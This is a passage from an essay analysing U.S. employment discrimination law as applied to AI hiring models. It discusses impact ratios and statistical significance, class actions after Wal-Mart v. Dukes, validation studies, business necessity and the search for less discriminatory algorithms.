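Suppose a model recommends 50% of men and 49% of women. The impact ratio is 0.98 however many people apply, but z grows with the square root of the number of applicants:

| Applicants in each group | Impact ratio | z |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.98 | 0.14 |
| 1,000 | 0.98 | 0.45 |
| 10,000 | 0.98 | 1.41 |
| 100,000 | 0.98 | 4.47 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.98 | 14.14 |

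The gap becomes statistically significant at about 19,200 applicants per group, although the model treats women no worse than before. With a million in each group, a gap of 0.14 percentage points is significant. Two large groups almost never have exactly the same average on anything a model might measure, so a model that scores millions of people will show a significant gap for almost any pair of groups.

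A fixed model always gives the same score to the same inputs, so the element of chance is who happened to apply. A high z means that the gap would probably recur with another batch of similar applicants, but it does not distinguish a slightly uneven model from a badly biased one.

The First Circuit was confident that its rule would not lead to lawsuits over trivial gaps. One reason was that claimants need large samples to prove small effects, and large samples are often unavailable. A vendor with millions of stored results removes that obstacle. The other reason was that claimants who rely on a tiny gap may have to prove, with equal statistical confidence, that an alternative would make it smaller. That is hard with a new drug test, which a police department would have to try on thousands of officers. It is much easier with software, because an expert can run the old and new models on the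 same stored applications. Both safeguards are therefore weaker in a lawsuit over a widely used model than they were in Boston.

Under *Jones*, then, many widely used models would give some group a prima facie case, and employers would have to defend them on other grounds. A court that follows *Waisome* would first ask whether the gap is large enough. In either court, lawyers will argue about the size of the gap, which they can describe in several ways. In the example with a million women, the impact ratio is 0.98 and each woman's chance of a recommendation is one percentage point lower than a man's, but 10,000 more women would have received one at the men's rate. This last figure grows as employers use the model more, even if the model gets no worse, so it is a good estimate of how many people a correction would help but a poor measure of the model's bias.

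The impact ratio has its own weakness, because it depends on where the employer sets the cutoff. Suppose two groups' scores follow bell curves of the same width, but one group's average is 0.3 standard deviations lower. If the employer accepts 90% of the higher-scoring group, the impact ratio is 0.93. At 50% it falls to 0.76, and at 5% to 0.52. An employer could pass or fail the four-fifths rule by moving the cutoff without changing the model, so an expert should report the ratio at several cutoffs and compare the two groups' scores across the full range.

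Large numbers also don't prove causation. Title VII requires claimants to show that the challenged practice causes the disparity, and a high z-score is evidence only against chance. If recruiters make the final choice, a gap among the people hired may come from the recruiters. The expert should then compare the groups when the model issues its recommendations, before anyone can override them.

In the Boston case, the claimants' experts proposed that melanin binds cocaine to hair, so drug residue from the surroundings could make a non-user test positive. The department's experts answered that urine and blood tests showed similar racial differences. The First Circuit did not need to resolve this dispute at the first stage, because Black officers had tested positive at a higher rate, and the accuracy of those results was a question for the city's defence. By the same reasoning, an employer cannot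 defeat a prima facie case just by arguing that its model's low scores are accurate.

### What the experts argue about

Experts can disagree about the comparison pool even when the records are complete. One may leave out applicants who lack a required licence, while another keeps them in because the employer never checked. The *Hazelwood* opinion supports limiting the comparison to qualified people when a job needs special qualifications. It distinguished teaching from truck driving, which many people can do or readily learn. Combining the results for different jobs can hide disparities in some of them.

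The employer's conduct may also have shaped the pool. Hazelwood's recruiters visited mostly white colleges and made no serious effort at Missouri's two predominantly Black ones. If the district had hired the same share of Black and white applicants, its applicant figures would have looked fair even though they left out the people it never tried to reach. Conversely, a company that recruits widely among women may attract many inexperienced applicants, which will lower its selection rate for women. The Uniform Guidelines mention both possibilities.

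Experts also disagree about which factors to control for. To control for experience, an expert compares applicants who have worked for the same number of years. When human managers make the decisions, this sensibly removes one innocent explanation for the gap. With a scoring model, it can be circular, because a model that does not use race as an input gives the same score to any two applicants whose inputs match. If the expert controls for every input, the racial gap must disappear, however much harm the model does. The result is some evidence against disparate treatment, because it shows that the model did not use race directly. It does not rebut a disparate impact claim, which challenges the effect of those inputs.

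A control can also be tainted, meaning it already contains discrimination. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women of equal ability seek promotion, and biased managers have rated 600 of the men but only 300 of the women as strong performers. A model recommends 80% of the strong performers and 20% of everyone else. It selects 560 men and 380 women, an impact ratio of 0.68. But men and women with the same rating are selected at the same rate, so an expert who controls for ratings will find no gap. Before accepting such a control, a court should ask who produced the ratings and whether they predict anything besides the managers' opinions.

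The pool in *Hazelwood* raised a related difficulty. The city's policy of seeking a half-Black staff might have inflated the 15.4% figure, but excluding the city would also exclude Black teachers who might gladly have worked in the suburbs. The Court asked for evidence of how large the distortion was, which is better than automatically accepting or rejecting a questionable comparison.

All these calculations require knowing which group each applicant belongs to. About 60% of the applicants in the pymetrics data had no recorded race, and some employers did not let pymetrics ask. Missing ages are a similar problem in the lawsuit over Workday's hiring software. Experts sometimes estimate race from names and addresses, but Bommasani and colleagues had no names and did not try to estimate it.

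If the applicants who state their race are typical of all applicants, missing answers weaken the evidence without biasing it. With answers from 40% of applicants, the impact ratio should stay about the same, but a z of 2.5 would fall to about 1.6, below the usual threshold. That loss hardly matters in a very large dataset. It would be more serious if applicants who state their race differ from those who do not, because collecting more data in the same way would not correct the bias. Bommasani and colleagues expect that their figures understate the total adverse impact, because they could not count affected applicants who gave no race and had to drop jobs with too few answers. This is likely for the totals, but the impact ratio for a particular job could be too high or too low.

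Public data may also become scarcer. The EEOC (2026) proposed in July to abolish the EEO-1 to EEO-6 reports, in which employers, unions and schools count their workers or members by race and sex. These reports do not cover job applicants, so they cannot show how a model scored anyone, but they help investigators notice when an employer's workforce looks very different from others in the same industry. That difference is often the first reason to ask for applicant records.

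## Wal-Mart v. Dukes: many managers compared with one shared test

People disadvantaged by a large gap in selection rates need more than the gap itself to sue together. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Wal-Mart Stores, Inc. v. Dukes* (2011), the claimants had national statistics, but they could not bring a class action because thousands of managers had made the decisions. The Court contrasted their case with one about a single biased test. A scoring model is much more like that test than like thousands of managers.

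### Pay and promotion in 3,400 stores

Wal-Mart employed more than a million people in about 3,400 stores. Local managers set hourly wages within a $2 range for each position. They also used their own criteria to choose support managers, the first step towards a management career. The company did not regularly post vacancies, and the trial judge described promotion as a "tap on the shoulder". Candidates for management training needed an above-average rating, a year in their current job and a willingness to relocate, but regional and district managers could choose freely among those who qualified.

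Three women sued on behalf of about 1.5 million current and former employees. Betty Dukes, a greeter in California, complained about unequal discipline and pay. Christine Kwapnoski said a manager had told her to "doll up", and Edith Arana said a manager had brushed off her requests for management training. They argued that managers used their discretion in favour of men, which had a disparate impact, and that Wal-Mart knew this and refused to limit that discretion, which amounted to disparate treatment. They did not allege an official policy against promoting women, but said that a strong corporate culture spread the same bias to every store.

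Women held 70% of the hourly jobs in the stores but only 33% of management jobs. The statistician Richard Drogin analysed promotions region by region and concluded that only discrimination could explain the gaps. The labour economist Marc Bendick found that Wal-Mart promoted a smaller percentage of women than its competitors did. The claimants also filed about 120 accounts of individual women's experiences. The sociologist William Bielby testified that the company's culture made it "vulnerable" to gender bias.

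### Why the majority found no common question

Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for five of the nine justices, pointed out that any competent lawyer can list questions that all class members share, such as whether they all work for Wal-Mart, but that settle none of their claims. He took from *Cooper* the idea that a Title VII claim depends on the reason for a particular decision, and the women were challenging millions of decisions. Without some "glue" to hold the reasons for those decisions together, a trial could not give all the women the same answer to the question "why was I disfavored".

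The women had proved only one companywide policy, which was to give managers discretion. Scalia called this "a policy against having uniform employment practices". He expected most managers to use fair criteria if left alone. Some might reward test scores or educational achievements that put women at a disadvantage, and others might discriminate on purpose. Proving a claim against one manager would therefore not help prove a claim against another.

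The majority thought none of the evidence filled this gap. Bielby conceded that he could not calculate whether stereotypes determined 0.5% or 95% of the company's decisions. A regional disparity might come from a small number of stores. Even a disparity in every store would not be enough, because managers would defend themselves by citing different criteria and different local supplies of qualified women. The plaintiffs offered one individual account for every 12,500 class members, compared with one for every eight in the *Teamsters* case, and had none from 14 states.

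Scalia's emphasis on reasons suits disparate treatment better than disparate impact. *Cooper* was about intentional discrimination. In a disparate impact claim, the class members must have been harmed by the same practice.

Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, joined by three other justices, argued in dissent that the whole class did share a common question, which was the disputed one of whether Wal-Mart discriminated by giving managers everywhere the same freedom and no standards for using it. She also thought the majority had considered the differences between the women too early. Those differences belonged under a separate Rule 23 requirement, for most class actions over money, that common questions "predominate" over individual ones. The majority agreed that a single common question was enough, but found none.

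Ginsburg also objected to the majority's reading of the statistics. Drogin had controlled for the store where each employee worked and found disparities within stores. This is a good answer to the suggestion that women simply worked in lower-paying stores, but it does not completely answer Scalia, because a minority of stores could still account for the average within-store gap.

All nine justices agreed that the women should not have sought backpay under Rule 23(b)(2), which is meant for a single order that helps everyone in the class at once, such as an injunction. Backpay differs from person to person, and Wal-Mart was entitled to contest each woman's award, as at the second stage in *Teamsters*. Scalia rejected the appeals court's suggestion of trying a random sample of claims and applying the results to everyone else, calling it "Trial by Formula". Backpay claims like these belong under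 Rule 23(b)(3), which adds the predominance requirement and entitles class members to notice.

### The biased test in General Telephone v. Falcon

The majority took its contrast between managers and tests from an earlier U.S. Supreme Court decision, *General Telephone Co. of the Southwest v. Falcon* (1982). Mariano Falcon, a Mexican-American employee in Irving, Texas, applied to become a field inspector, but the company promoted white colleagues with less seniority. He sued over his own promotion and on behalf of Mexican-Americans whom the company had refused to hire. The trial judge found that the company had discriminated against Falcon in promotion but not in hiring, and against the class in hiring but not in promotion. The Supreme Court thought the two claims might as well have been tried separately, and ruled that Falcon's experience alone did not entitle him to represent the applicants.

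In a footnote, the Court described two situations in which a class of both applicants and employees might be acceptable. One was "significant proof" of a general policy of discrimination that showed itself in the same way in hiring and promotion. The other was a biased testing procedure that the employer used on everyone. A class action for all those whom the test might have harmed, the Court wrote, "clearly would satisfy the commonality and typicality requirements of Rule 23(a)". (Typicality means that the claims of the people who bring the case resemble those of the class.)

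Scalia quoted this passage in *Dukes* and said that it did not apply to Wal-Mart, which had no "testing procedure or other companywide evaluation method". The point of leaving decisions to managers was to avoid a common standard. An employer that scores every applicant with one model has chosen a common standard, so its applicants can rely on the passage that counted against Dukes. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California has already cited it in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (2025).

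Neither Falcon nor Dukes involved a challenge to a test, so the Court has endorsed the principle twice without applying it. The footnote also concerns one employer and one procedure. If a company uses a separate model for each job, as pymetrics clients did, applicants for different jobs have taken different tests, and a court may want a separate class for each job.

### A hundred managers and one model

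Suppose a company has 100 sites, and each receives 100 applications from group A and 100 from group B. At 80 sites, the manager selects 50% of each group. At the other 20, the manager selects 50% of group A and 30% of group B. A competitor of the same size uses one model, which selects 50% of group A and 46% of group B at every site.

| | 100 managers | One model |
|---|---|---|
| Group A selected | 5,000 of 10,000 (50%) | 5,000 of 10,000 (50%) |
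| Group B selected | 4,600 of 10,000 (46%) | 4,600 of 10,000 (46%) |
| Impact ratio | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Gap in standard deviations | 5.7 | 5.7 |
| Gap at each site | None at 80 sites, 20 points at 20 sites | 4 points at all 100 sites |

The totals are identical, and both companies selected 400 fewer people from group B than they would have at group A's rate. But of the 5,400 people from group B whom the first company rejected, 4,000 had applied to managers who selected both groups at the same rate, so they have no disparity to complain about. Evidence against the other 20 managers would not help them, and a trial would have to examine the sites one at a time to find out who belonged in the case. Scalia made this objection to the regional figures in *Dukes*.

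At the second company, all 5,400 faced the same scoring rule, so whether the rule disadvantages group B and whether the company can justify it have the same answers for everyone. Looking at each site separately would hide the disparity, because a gap of four percentage points among 200 applicants is only about 0.6 standard deviations, which isn't significant. Each of the 20 uneven managers, by contrast, would show a disparity of 2.9 standard deviations. Pooling the results makes sense for the model because the same rule produced all of them.

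Neither company has necessarily broken the law. The 20 managers may have been filling jobs that require a licence, which fewer of group B's applicants held. The model may measure something the work requires. Both companies also pass the four-fifths rule, and a court that follows *Waisome* might consider the gap too small to matter.

The lack of a companywide class does not clear the 20 managers either. The people they rejected can bring individual claims, or perhaps a smaller class action for each manager's applicants. Scalia's own example of a contention common to a class was bias by the same supervisor.

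The same hiring model may select two groups at equal rates in one city and unequal rates in another because the applicants differ. An employer could then argue, as Wal-Mart did, that its sites have little in common. That argument is weaker when every site uses the same model, since the variation comes from the applicants and not from the rule. It becomes stronger if the sites set different cutoffs, or if some recruiters follow the model's recommendations and others ignore them.

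### Naming the particular practice

Managers' discretion can still support a disparate impact claim, as the U.S. Supreme Court had held in *Watson v. Fort Worth Bank & Trust* (1988). Clara Watson, a Black employee of a bank with about 80 staff, applied for four promotions, and white supervisors chose a white candidate each time. The bank had no formal criteria for promotion. Someone had apparently told Watson that a teller's job involved a lot of money "for blacks to have to count". The lower courts considered only intentional discrimination because they believed disparate impact claims were limited to objective requirements such as tests and diplomas.

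The Supreme Court disagreed, partly because an employer could otherwise escape liability for a biased test by adding a brief interview and calling the whole process subjective. The same reasoning applies when an employer says that its software only recommends candidates and a recruiter makes the final decision. The software's scoring can still be challenged under disparate impact law.

Four of the justices in *Watson* added that a claimant must identify the specific employment practice responsible for a disparity, especially where the employer mixes fixed rules with personal judgement. Congress later wrote a version of this requirement into Title VII through the Civil Rights Act of 1991. Claimants must show that each practice they challenge causes a disparate impact, unless they can demonstrate that the elements of the employer's decision-making process cannot be separated for analysis. In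 that case, the court may treat the whole process as one practice. The age discrimination statute has no such exception, so older applicants have more reason to be precise about which practice they challenge.

The simplest way for an applicant to meet this requirement when challenging an opaque model is to name the score and its cutoff as the practice. The four justices remarked that identifying the practice had been relatively easy in cases about standardised tests, where the practice was the test. By analogy, an applicant should not have to say which of a model's hundreds of inputs caused the harm.

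The employer's best reply is that the model is only one step in the hiring process. A typical process might start with a question about work permits, then extract information from the résumé, score it and send the best candidates to a recruiter. If the software records who dropped out at each step, an expert can measure the disparity each step causes, and a claimant who challenges "the hiring system" as a whole has not identified the step responsible, as required.

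The 1991 exception will therefore help claimants more with what happens inside the model than with the steps around it. A model might reject people who have both a career break and a history of part-time work. Of 100 men, 20 have had a break and 20 have worked part-time, but only four have done both. Of 100 women, the same numbers have done each, but 16 have done both. Rejecting everyone with a career break, or everyone who has worked part-time, would exclude equal numbers of men and women. Rejecting only people with both excludes four times as many women as men. A claimant who had to blame a single input would lose, even though the model causes the gap.

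However, a model that is opaque to an applicant may still be separable, because its vendor may easily be able to remove an input and run it again. The claimant must show that the elements cannot be separated, so calling the model a black box is not enough. The claim is more persuasive if experts with full access cannot isolate each element's effect, or if the employer kept only the final decisions and no record of the steps.

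### Companywide policies after Dukes

Class actions can still proceed after *Dukes* against companies whose local managers have some discretion. In *George McReynolds, et al v. Merrill Lynch, Pierce, Fenner* (2012), Judge Richard Posner allowed one on behalf of 700 Black brokers. Merrill Lynch had about 15,000 brokers in 600 branch offices, and 135 regional directors had a say in their pay. The trial judge had thought this arrangement was too similar to Wal-Mart's.

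The brokers, however, challenged two policies set by head office. One let brokers form their own teams, whose members shared clients. The other distributed a departing broker's accounts, favouring colleagues who already brought in the most revenue. According to the claimants, white brokers tended to team up with each other. Black brokers who could not join a good team earned less revenue, so they received fewer accounts and fell further behind.

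Posner accepted that local discretion also affected brokers' pay, but asked whether the companywide policies made any discrimination worse. Whether they did was a common question, as was whether business necessity justified them. The distinction from *Dukes* is narrow, because letting brokers choose their teammates also gives them discretion. A hiring model is a clearer case, since recruiters cannot alter the scores. If recruiters can overrule the scores, a court can still ask how much the model adds to the disparity they would have produced without it.

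The ruling covered only those common questions and a possible injunction. If the brokers won, hundreds of separate trials might follow to decide who had lost money and how much. Without proof of intent, they could recover backpay but not compensatory or punitive damages. Most brokers earned at least $100,000 a year, which made individual suits worthwhile. Few applicants rejected by software for a shop job would have enough money at stake to sue individually, so as a class they might win a change to the model but very little money.

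In the Ninth Circuit case *Stockwell v. City & Cnty. of San Francisco* (2014), police officers over 40 alleged that a change of exam had a disparate impact by age. They had qualified under the Q-35, which the department had used to promote officers to investigative posts, as the lawyers David and Maechtlen recount. In 2005 the department abandoned the Q-35 and began giving the work to new sergeants who had passed a different exam, the Q-50.

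The trial judge refused to certify a class, and the Ninth Circuit reversed because the judge had considered whether the claim had merit instead of whether its questions were common to the class. *Dukes* allows a judge to consider the merits only as far as commonality requires. In a case about a hiring model, the judge deciding certification should therefore ask whether the applicants all faced the same scoring rule. If a flaw in their statistics later defeated the claim, it would do so for all of them.

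The officers asked a third time for class certification, and Judge Phyllis Hamilton turned them down again, as Seyfarth's *Stock-Not So-Well* (2015) reported.

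## Griggs, Albemarle and Teal: the defences open to an employer

In a disparate impact claim under Title VII, the claimant must first show that a particular practice causes a disparity. The employer must then prove that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". Even if the employer proves this, the claimant can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an alternative practice that would do less harm.

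In *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989), the Supreme Court required employers only to produce some evidence of a justification, which claimants then had to disprove. Congress reversed that part of the decision in 1991, so employers must now prove business necessity themselves. An employer therefore loses if the evidence on whether its hiring model predicts good work is evenly balanced.

### Griggs and the origin of business necessity

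The defence comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Griggs v. Duke Power Co* (1971). Duke Power's plant in Draper, North Carolina, had confined Black workers to its labour department, where the best job paid less than the worst job in any other department. On the day Title VII took effect, the company began requiring new recruits for the better departments to pass two aptitude tests as well as hold a high school diploma. It later let existing workers without a diploma transfer if they passed the tests. In 1960, 34% of white men in North Carolina had finished high school, compared with 12% of Black men.

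The lower courts found no discriminatory intent, but the Supreme Court held that good intentions did not excuse requirements that worked as "built-in headwinds" against Black workers and had no proven connection to the jobs. White employees hired before the diploma rule were doing those jobs well without a diploma. An employer could use tests if they were "demonstrably a reasonable measure of job performance", a phrase Martin quotes in *Griggs v. Duke Power*.

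### Connecticut v. Teal: a balanced result after a biased test

Employers sometimes try to defeat the claim at the first step by pointing to the people they finally chose. Connecticut tried this in *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982). Winnie Teal and three other Black employees of the state's welfare agency had worked as provisional supervisors for almost two years. They had to pass a written exam to keep the posts, and all four failed. About a month before the trial, the state promoted 46 of the candidates who had passed.

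| Stage | Black candidates | White candidates | Black rate ÷ white rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed the exam | 26 of 48 (54.2%) | 206 of 259 (79.5%) | 0.68 |
| Promoted, among those who passed | 11 of 26 (42.3%) | 35 of 206 (17.0%) | 2.49 |
| Promoted, among all who took the exam | 11 of 48 (22.9%) | 35 of 259 (13.5%) | 1.70 |

In Connecticut v. Teal, Black candidates passed the state's promotion exam at a lower rate than white candidates, a gap of 3.8 standard deviations, but the state promoted Black candidates at a higher rate overall. Connecticut argued that this "bottom line" was a complete defence. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected the argument by five votes to four. Justice Brennan wrote for the majority that Title VII protects individuals, and that promoting other Black employees did nothing for those the exam had eliminated. Connecticut could still defend the exam by proving that it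 measured skills the job required.

Justice Lewis Powell argued that because the claimants had used group figures to prove discrimination, the state should have been free to answer with its own. His argument is reasonable if disparate impact law serves only to infer that an employer has treated a group badly overall. It is weaker if the law also requires each barrier to have some connection with the work, as *Griggs* held.

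Connecticut's way of balancing its results would also be risky today. The appeals court found that the state had used an affirmative-action programme to choose among the candidates who passed, although the state disputed this. An employer that corrects a biased first step by favouring one race at the next may face a disparate impact claim from the people excluded at the first step and a disparate treatment claim from those who lost out at the second.

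### "A human made the final decision"

Suppose a model recommends 300 of 1,000 men and 200 of 1,000 women, and recruiters consider only the people it recommends. They hire 30 men and 30 women. The hiring rates are equal, but the impact ratio for the model's recommendations is 0.67. Under *Teal*, the 800 women the model did not recommend can still challenge it. The recruiters made the final hiring decisions, but they never considered these women, so they could not correct the model's mistakes.

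The defence is stronger if a recruiter reads every application and treats the score as one factor among several. *Teal* concerned a pass-fail barrier, and a low score that recruiters often disregard is not such a barrier. The claimants would then have to show that the score changes who gets hired.

One way to test whether the model or the recruiters decide who gets an interview is to compare applicants who scored just above the cutoff with those who scored just below it, since they should be very similar in other respects. If recruiters interview 10% of the first group and 9% of the second, the model's label makes little difference. If they interview 10% of the first group and none of the second, the model is making the decision. Records of which files the recruiters opened and how often they overruled a recommendation also help. A written policy of human review is much weaker evidence.

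The Supreme Court rejected a similar defence in a case about intentional discrimination, *Staub v. Proctor Hospital* (2011). A hospital's personnel manager dismissed an army reservist, relying on accusations by supervisors who were allegedly hostile to his military service. The Court declined to hold that the manager's review automatically protected the hospital. The Court's rule requires a supervisor who intends to cause harm, so it doesn't apply directly to a model, but the case shows why a court should ask what the final decision-maker relied on.

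### How Albemarle Paper's validation study failed

At the second step, employers usually offer a validation study, which tests whether a selection procedure measures or predicts what the job requires. *Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody* (1975) shows how such a study can fail. A paper mill in Roanoke Rapids, North Carolina, required applicants for its skilled lines of work to pass two general ability tests. Shortly before trial, it hired an industrial psychologist, who spent half a day at the mill and designed a study that the mill's own officials carried out. The study compared employees' test scores with their supervisors' rankings in ten job groups.

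The Supreme Court found several defects:

- The results were patchy. The two tests together had a significant correlation with the rankings in only two of the ten groups.
- Nobody had given the supervisors a clear standard for deciding who did a better job, so the Court could not tell what their rankings measured.
- Most of the jobs were near the top of the mill's promotion ladders, while the tests decided who could start at the bottom.
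- The study covered experienced workers, almost all of them white. The people applying were younger, mostly inexperienced and often not white.

All these defects can recur in a hiring model. An employer might ask managers to name their best staff without defining "best", train a model on senior employees and then use it to screen school leavers.

### Criterion, content and construct validity

Under the Uniform Guidelines, an employer can validate a selection procedure in three ways. Criterion-related validity means scores correlate with important parts of job performance, such as sales or error rates. Content validity means the test contains a representative sample of the work, such as a typing test for a typist. Construct validity means the test measures a characteristic that matters for the job, such as the ability to plan.

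Content validity is of little use for an online game that looks nothing like the job. Construct validity requires the vendor to show that the game measures planning and that the job needs it. Most scoring models therefore depend on criterion-related validity, and the evidence for it should come from people who were not in the training data. A model trained to separate successful employees from everyone else will do so on its training examples even if it has only memorised their quirks.

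Whether a correlation between a model's scores and job performance is statistically significant depends partly on sample size, as it does for a selection gap. With 50 employees, the correlation must reach about 0.28 to be significant at the 5% level. With 10,000, a correlation of 0.02 is enough, although it explains only 0.04% of the variation in performance. An employer that dismisses a small selection gap as trivial should not rely on an equally trivial correlation to justify its model.

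### Using a model validated at another employer

Validating a test at one employer can support its use at another, but not automatically. In *Albemarle*, the Supreme Court applied the EEOC's earlier guidelines, which allowed an employer to extend a test to an unstudied job only if that job did not differ significantly from the jobs in the study. The Uniform Guidelines let an employer rely on someone else's study if job analyses show that workers in both places perform substantially the same major tasks. They do not allow a vendor's sales literature or a test's general reputation to substitute for evidence of validity.

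That comparison has to go beyond job titles, because a "sales associate" may mostly sell furniture at one company and stack shelves at another. The measure of success matters too, because a model trained to predict who stays for a year does not necessarily predict who sells well. If the second employer sets a much higher cutoff, that cutoff may need its own justification.

Some industrial psychologists would require less local evidence. Frank Schmidt and John Hunter argued in the 1970s that much of the apparent variation in a test's validity between workplaces came from small samples, so results for general ability tests often carried over from one workplace to another. That argument is fair for a test backed by hundreds of studies, but it gives much less support to a new model that a vendor has checked at a few clients, especially if the model learned from one client's choice of star employees.

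### "The vendor built it"

Like an employer that buys an AI model, Duke Power bought its tests. They were the Wonderlic, a short intelligence test, and the Bennett, a test of mechanical understanding. Duke Power argued that Title VII protected professionally developed tests, but the Supreme Court read that protection as covering only job-related tests. The statute covers an employer that "uses" a practice that causes a disparate impact, and an employer that buys a model uses it as much as one that builds its own.

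Good faith in choosing a vendor can help rebut a claim of intentional discrimination. A contract may also require the vendor to pay the employer's legal costs, but this does not change whether the employer is liable. It is harder for the employer to prove that the model is job related, because the vendor has the training data and validation results and often a reason to keep them secret. An employer should secure access to them before signing the contract, since a court is unlikely to accept a trade secret as proof of business necessity. Whether the vendor is also liable is at issue in *Mobley v. Workday*.

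### How strict is business necessity?

In *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel argues for a much easier defence, advising the EEOC that a practice need only be a rational way to serve a valid business purpose. The Office would presume that aptitude tests, background checks and diploma requirements are job related, and would impose liability only for practices with no plausible connection to the job. It objects to the Uniform Guidelines partly because of the paperwork, which includes 34 "essential" items for a criterion-related study alone.

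The opinion's main argument is that the Constitution bars the government from pushing employers into hiring to racial quotas. Employers might adopt quotas to protect themselves if almost any practice has some disparate impact and is hard to justify. The opinion therefore treats disparate impact as a way to detect probable intentional discrimination, not as a separate kind of wrong.

The concern about quotas is serious, and the Supreme Court has expressed it too, but the proposed solution fits poorly with the statute. Title VII requires the employer to "demonstrate" that a practice is job related "for the position in question", and presuming that it is would seem to leave little of that burden. The lawyers took their "reasonable" and "valid interest" language from a case under the Fair Housing Act, which has no equivalent wording. In *Griggs* itself, the Court rejected a diploma requirement,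 the kind of practice the lawyers would now presume valid. The National Women's Law Center (2026), an advocacy group, defends the existing standard because it makes employers rely on job-related criteria.

The opinion does not bind courts, as Sullivan & Cromwell point out. Former agency leaders have called it a risk to employers, according to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026). An employer that stopped validating its model because of the opinion could still lose to a private claimant.

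The EEOC has also sent its proposal to rescind the Uniform Guidelines to the White House for review, as Law360 reported in *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The guidelines never had the force of a statute, and the EEOC acknowledges that it can make binding rules under Title VII only on procedure, recordkeeping and reporting. *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (National Law Review, 2026) explains that employers would lose an accepted method of proving business necessity but would still bear the burden of proving it. Courts may keep using the same principles, many of which come from *Albemarle* and from professional practice. OPM, the federal personnel office, has already dropped the guidelines but still requires federal agencies to base their hiring procedures on a sound analysis of the job.

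### The easier defence to age claims

The Age Discrimination in Employment Act allows an employer to rely on a "reasonable factor other than age". In *Smith v. City of Jackson* (2005), older police officers in Mississippi challenged a pay plan that gave proportionately larger raises to officers with less than five years' service. The Supreme Court held that workers could bring disparate impact claims under the age statute, but it ruled against these officers. The city wanted its junior salaries to match those of nearby forces, and the Court found the plan reasonable even if the city could have met that goal in other ways.

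In *Meacham v. Knolls Atomic Power Laboratory* (2008), the laboratory had managers rate employees for performance, flexibility and critical skills, added points for length of service, and used the totals to choose whom to lay off. Of the 31 people it laid off, 30 were at least 40 years old. The Court held that the employer must prove that the factor it relied on was reasonable, but does not have to prove business necessity.

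Unlike applicants challenging a racial gap, older applicants therefore cannot win just by finding a better model. An unused alternative may still matter, because a 2012 EEOC regulation treats the employer's efforts to assess and reduce the harm to older workers as relevant to whether its choice was reasonable. Federal courts disagree about whether job applicants, as opposed to employees, can bring disparate impact claims under the age statute. The Office of Legal Counsel left that statute out of its 2026 opinion.

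### Searching for a less discriminatory model

At the third step under Title VII, the alternative used to be another test or an interview. With software, it can be another version of the same model. Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply, and a vendor has trained two models on the same records:

| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Men recommended | 300 | 260 |
| Women recommended | 200 | 240 |
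| Impact ratio | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| Recommended applicants who would do the job well | 380 of 500 | 380 of 500 |

The employer gets equally good recruits from either model, but the second has a far smaller disparity. Computer scientists call the existence of such equally accurate models "model multiplicity". *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Black, Koepke and colleagues, 2024) argues that it is common enough for the law to expect companies to look for less discriminatory alternatives before they deploy a model. A developer can train many versions with different inputs, settings or random starting points, then compare their accuracy and disparities on applicants who were not in the training data.

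Under Title VII, however, the claimant must prove that a less discriminatory alternative exists, and rejected applicants have neither the data nor the model. Black and her colleagues would place the duty to search for one on the companies that can do so at little expense. Without that duty, claimants need access to the model during the lawsuit, and an employer may argue that it never "refused" an alternative nobody had offered.

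There is also a dispute about how good the alternative must be. The Office of Legal Counsel requires it to be equally effective, including in cost, and would reject it if its effectiveness were reasonably debatable. The words "equally effective" do not appear in the statute. The Office's opinion relies on *Wards Cove*, but Congress told courts to apply the law on alternatives as it stood on 4 June 1989, the day before that decision. Four justices had used similar language in *Watson* a year earlier, but they were not a majority. The Uniform Guidelines use a slightly looser test, under which the two procedures must be "substantially equally valid".

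A less discriminatory alternative can be hard to identify. A developer that compares 1,000 versions of a model on one set of applicants will probably pick one that did well partly by chance, and its disparity may grow when new people apply. Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas, in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, therefore argue that no purely numerical definition can settle what counts as a less discriminatory alternative, and that courts will need a standard of reasonableness. A claimant's expert should test the proposed model on fresh data before presenting it as an alternative.

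*Allocation Multiplicity* (Jain, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which uses healthcare as its case study, raises another limitation. When there are more qualified people than places, many selections would be equally good, but searching among equally accurate models may reveal only a few of them. If 100 applicants could all do a job well and there are ten vacancies, about 17 trillion different groups could fill them. A model that always takes the highest scores picks only one. Models trained on the same biased records may also all undervalue the same qualified people. An employer could instead set a minimum score and draw lots among everyone who reaches it, though the minimum would still need to be job related.

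### Ricci v. DeStefano and the safer fixes

An employer that finds a disparity can also be sued for trying to correct it. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), New Haven gave promotion exams to its firefighters. On the lieutenants' exam, 58% of white candidates passed, compared with 32% of Black and 20% of Hispanic candidates. No Black candidate on either exam scored high enough for immediate promotion. The city threw out the results because it feared a disparate impact claim. Seventeen white firefighters and one Hispanic firefighter then sued.

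The Supreme Court ruled for them by five votes to four. It held that discarding the results because of the candidates' race was disparate treatment unless the city had a "strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact. A large racial gap in the results was not enough, and the city needed strong evidence that the exams were not job related or that it had refused an equally valid and less discriminatory alternative. The Court added that, before giving a test, an employer may consider how to design it so that people of every race have a fair opportunity.

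Title VII also forbids employers to adjust scores, use different cutoffs or otherwise alter the results of employment tests because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Congress added this ban in 1991, after state employment services reported applicants' test results as percentiles within their own racial group. An employer should assume that the ban covers a model's scores.

The timing of a correction and the way it uses race therefore matter a great deal. These are common fixes, roughly from the safest to the most dangerous:

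- Removing an input that the job does not require, such as a penalty for career breaks, before the model scores anyone. The employer can justify the change without mentioning race or sex.
- Retraining the model on a better measure of performance, or on a wider range of successful employees.
- Testing several equally valid models before use and choosing the one with the smallest disparity. The *Ricci* passage about test design supports this.
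- Adding a penalty for racial gaps during training. The finished model need not know anyone's race, but race has influenced its design, and the law is less settled.
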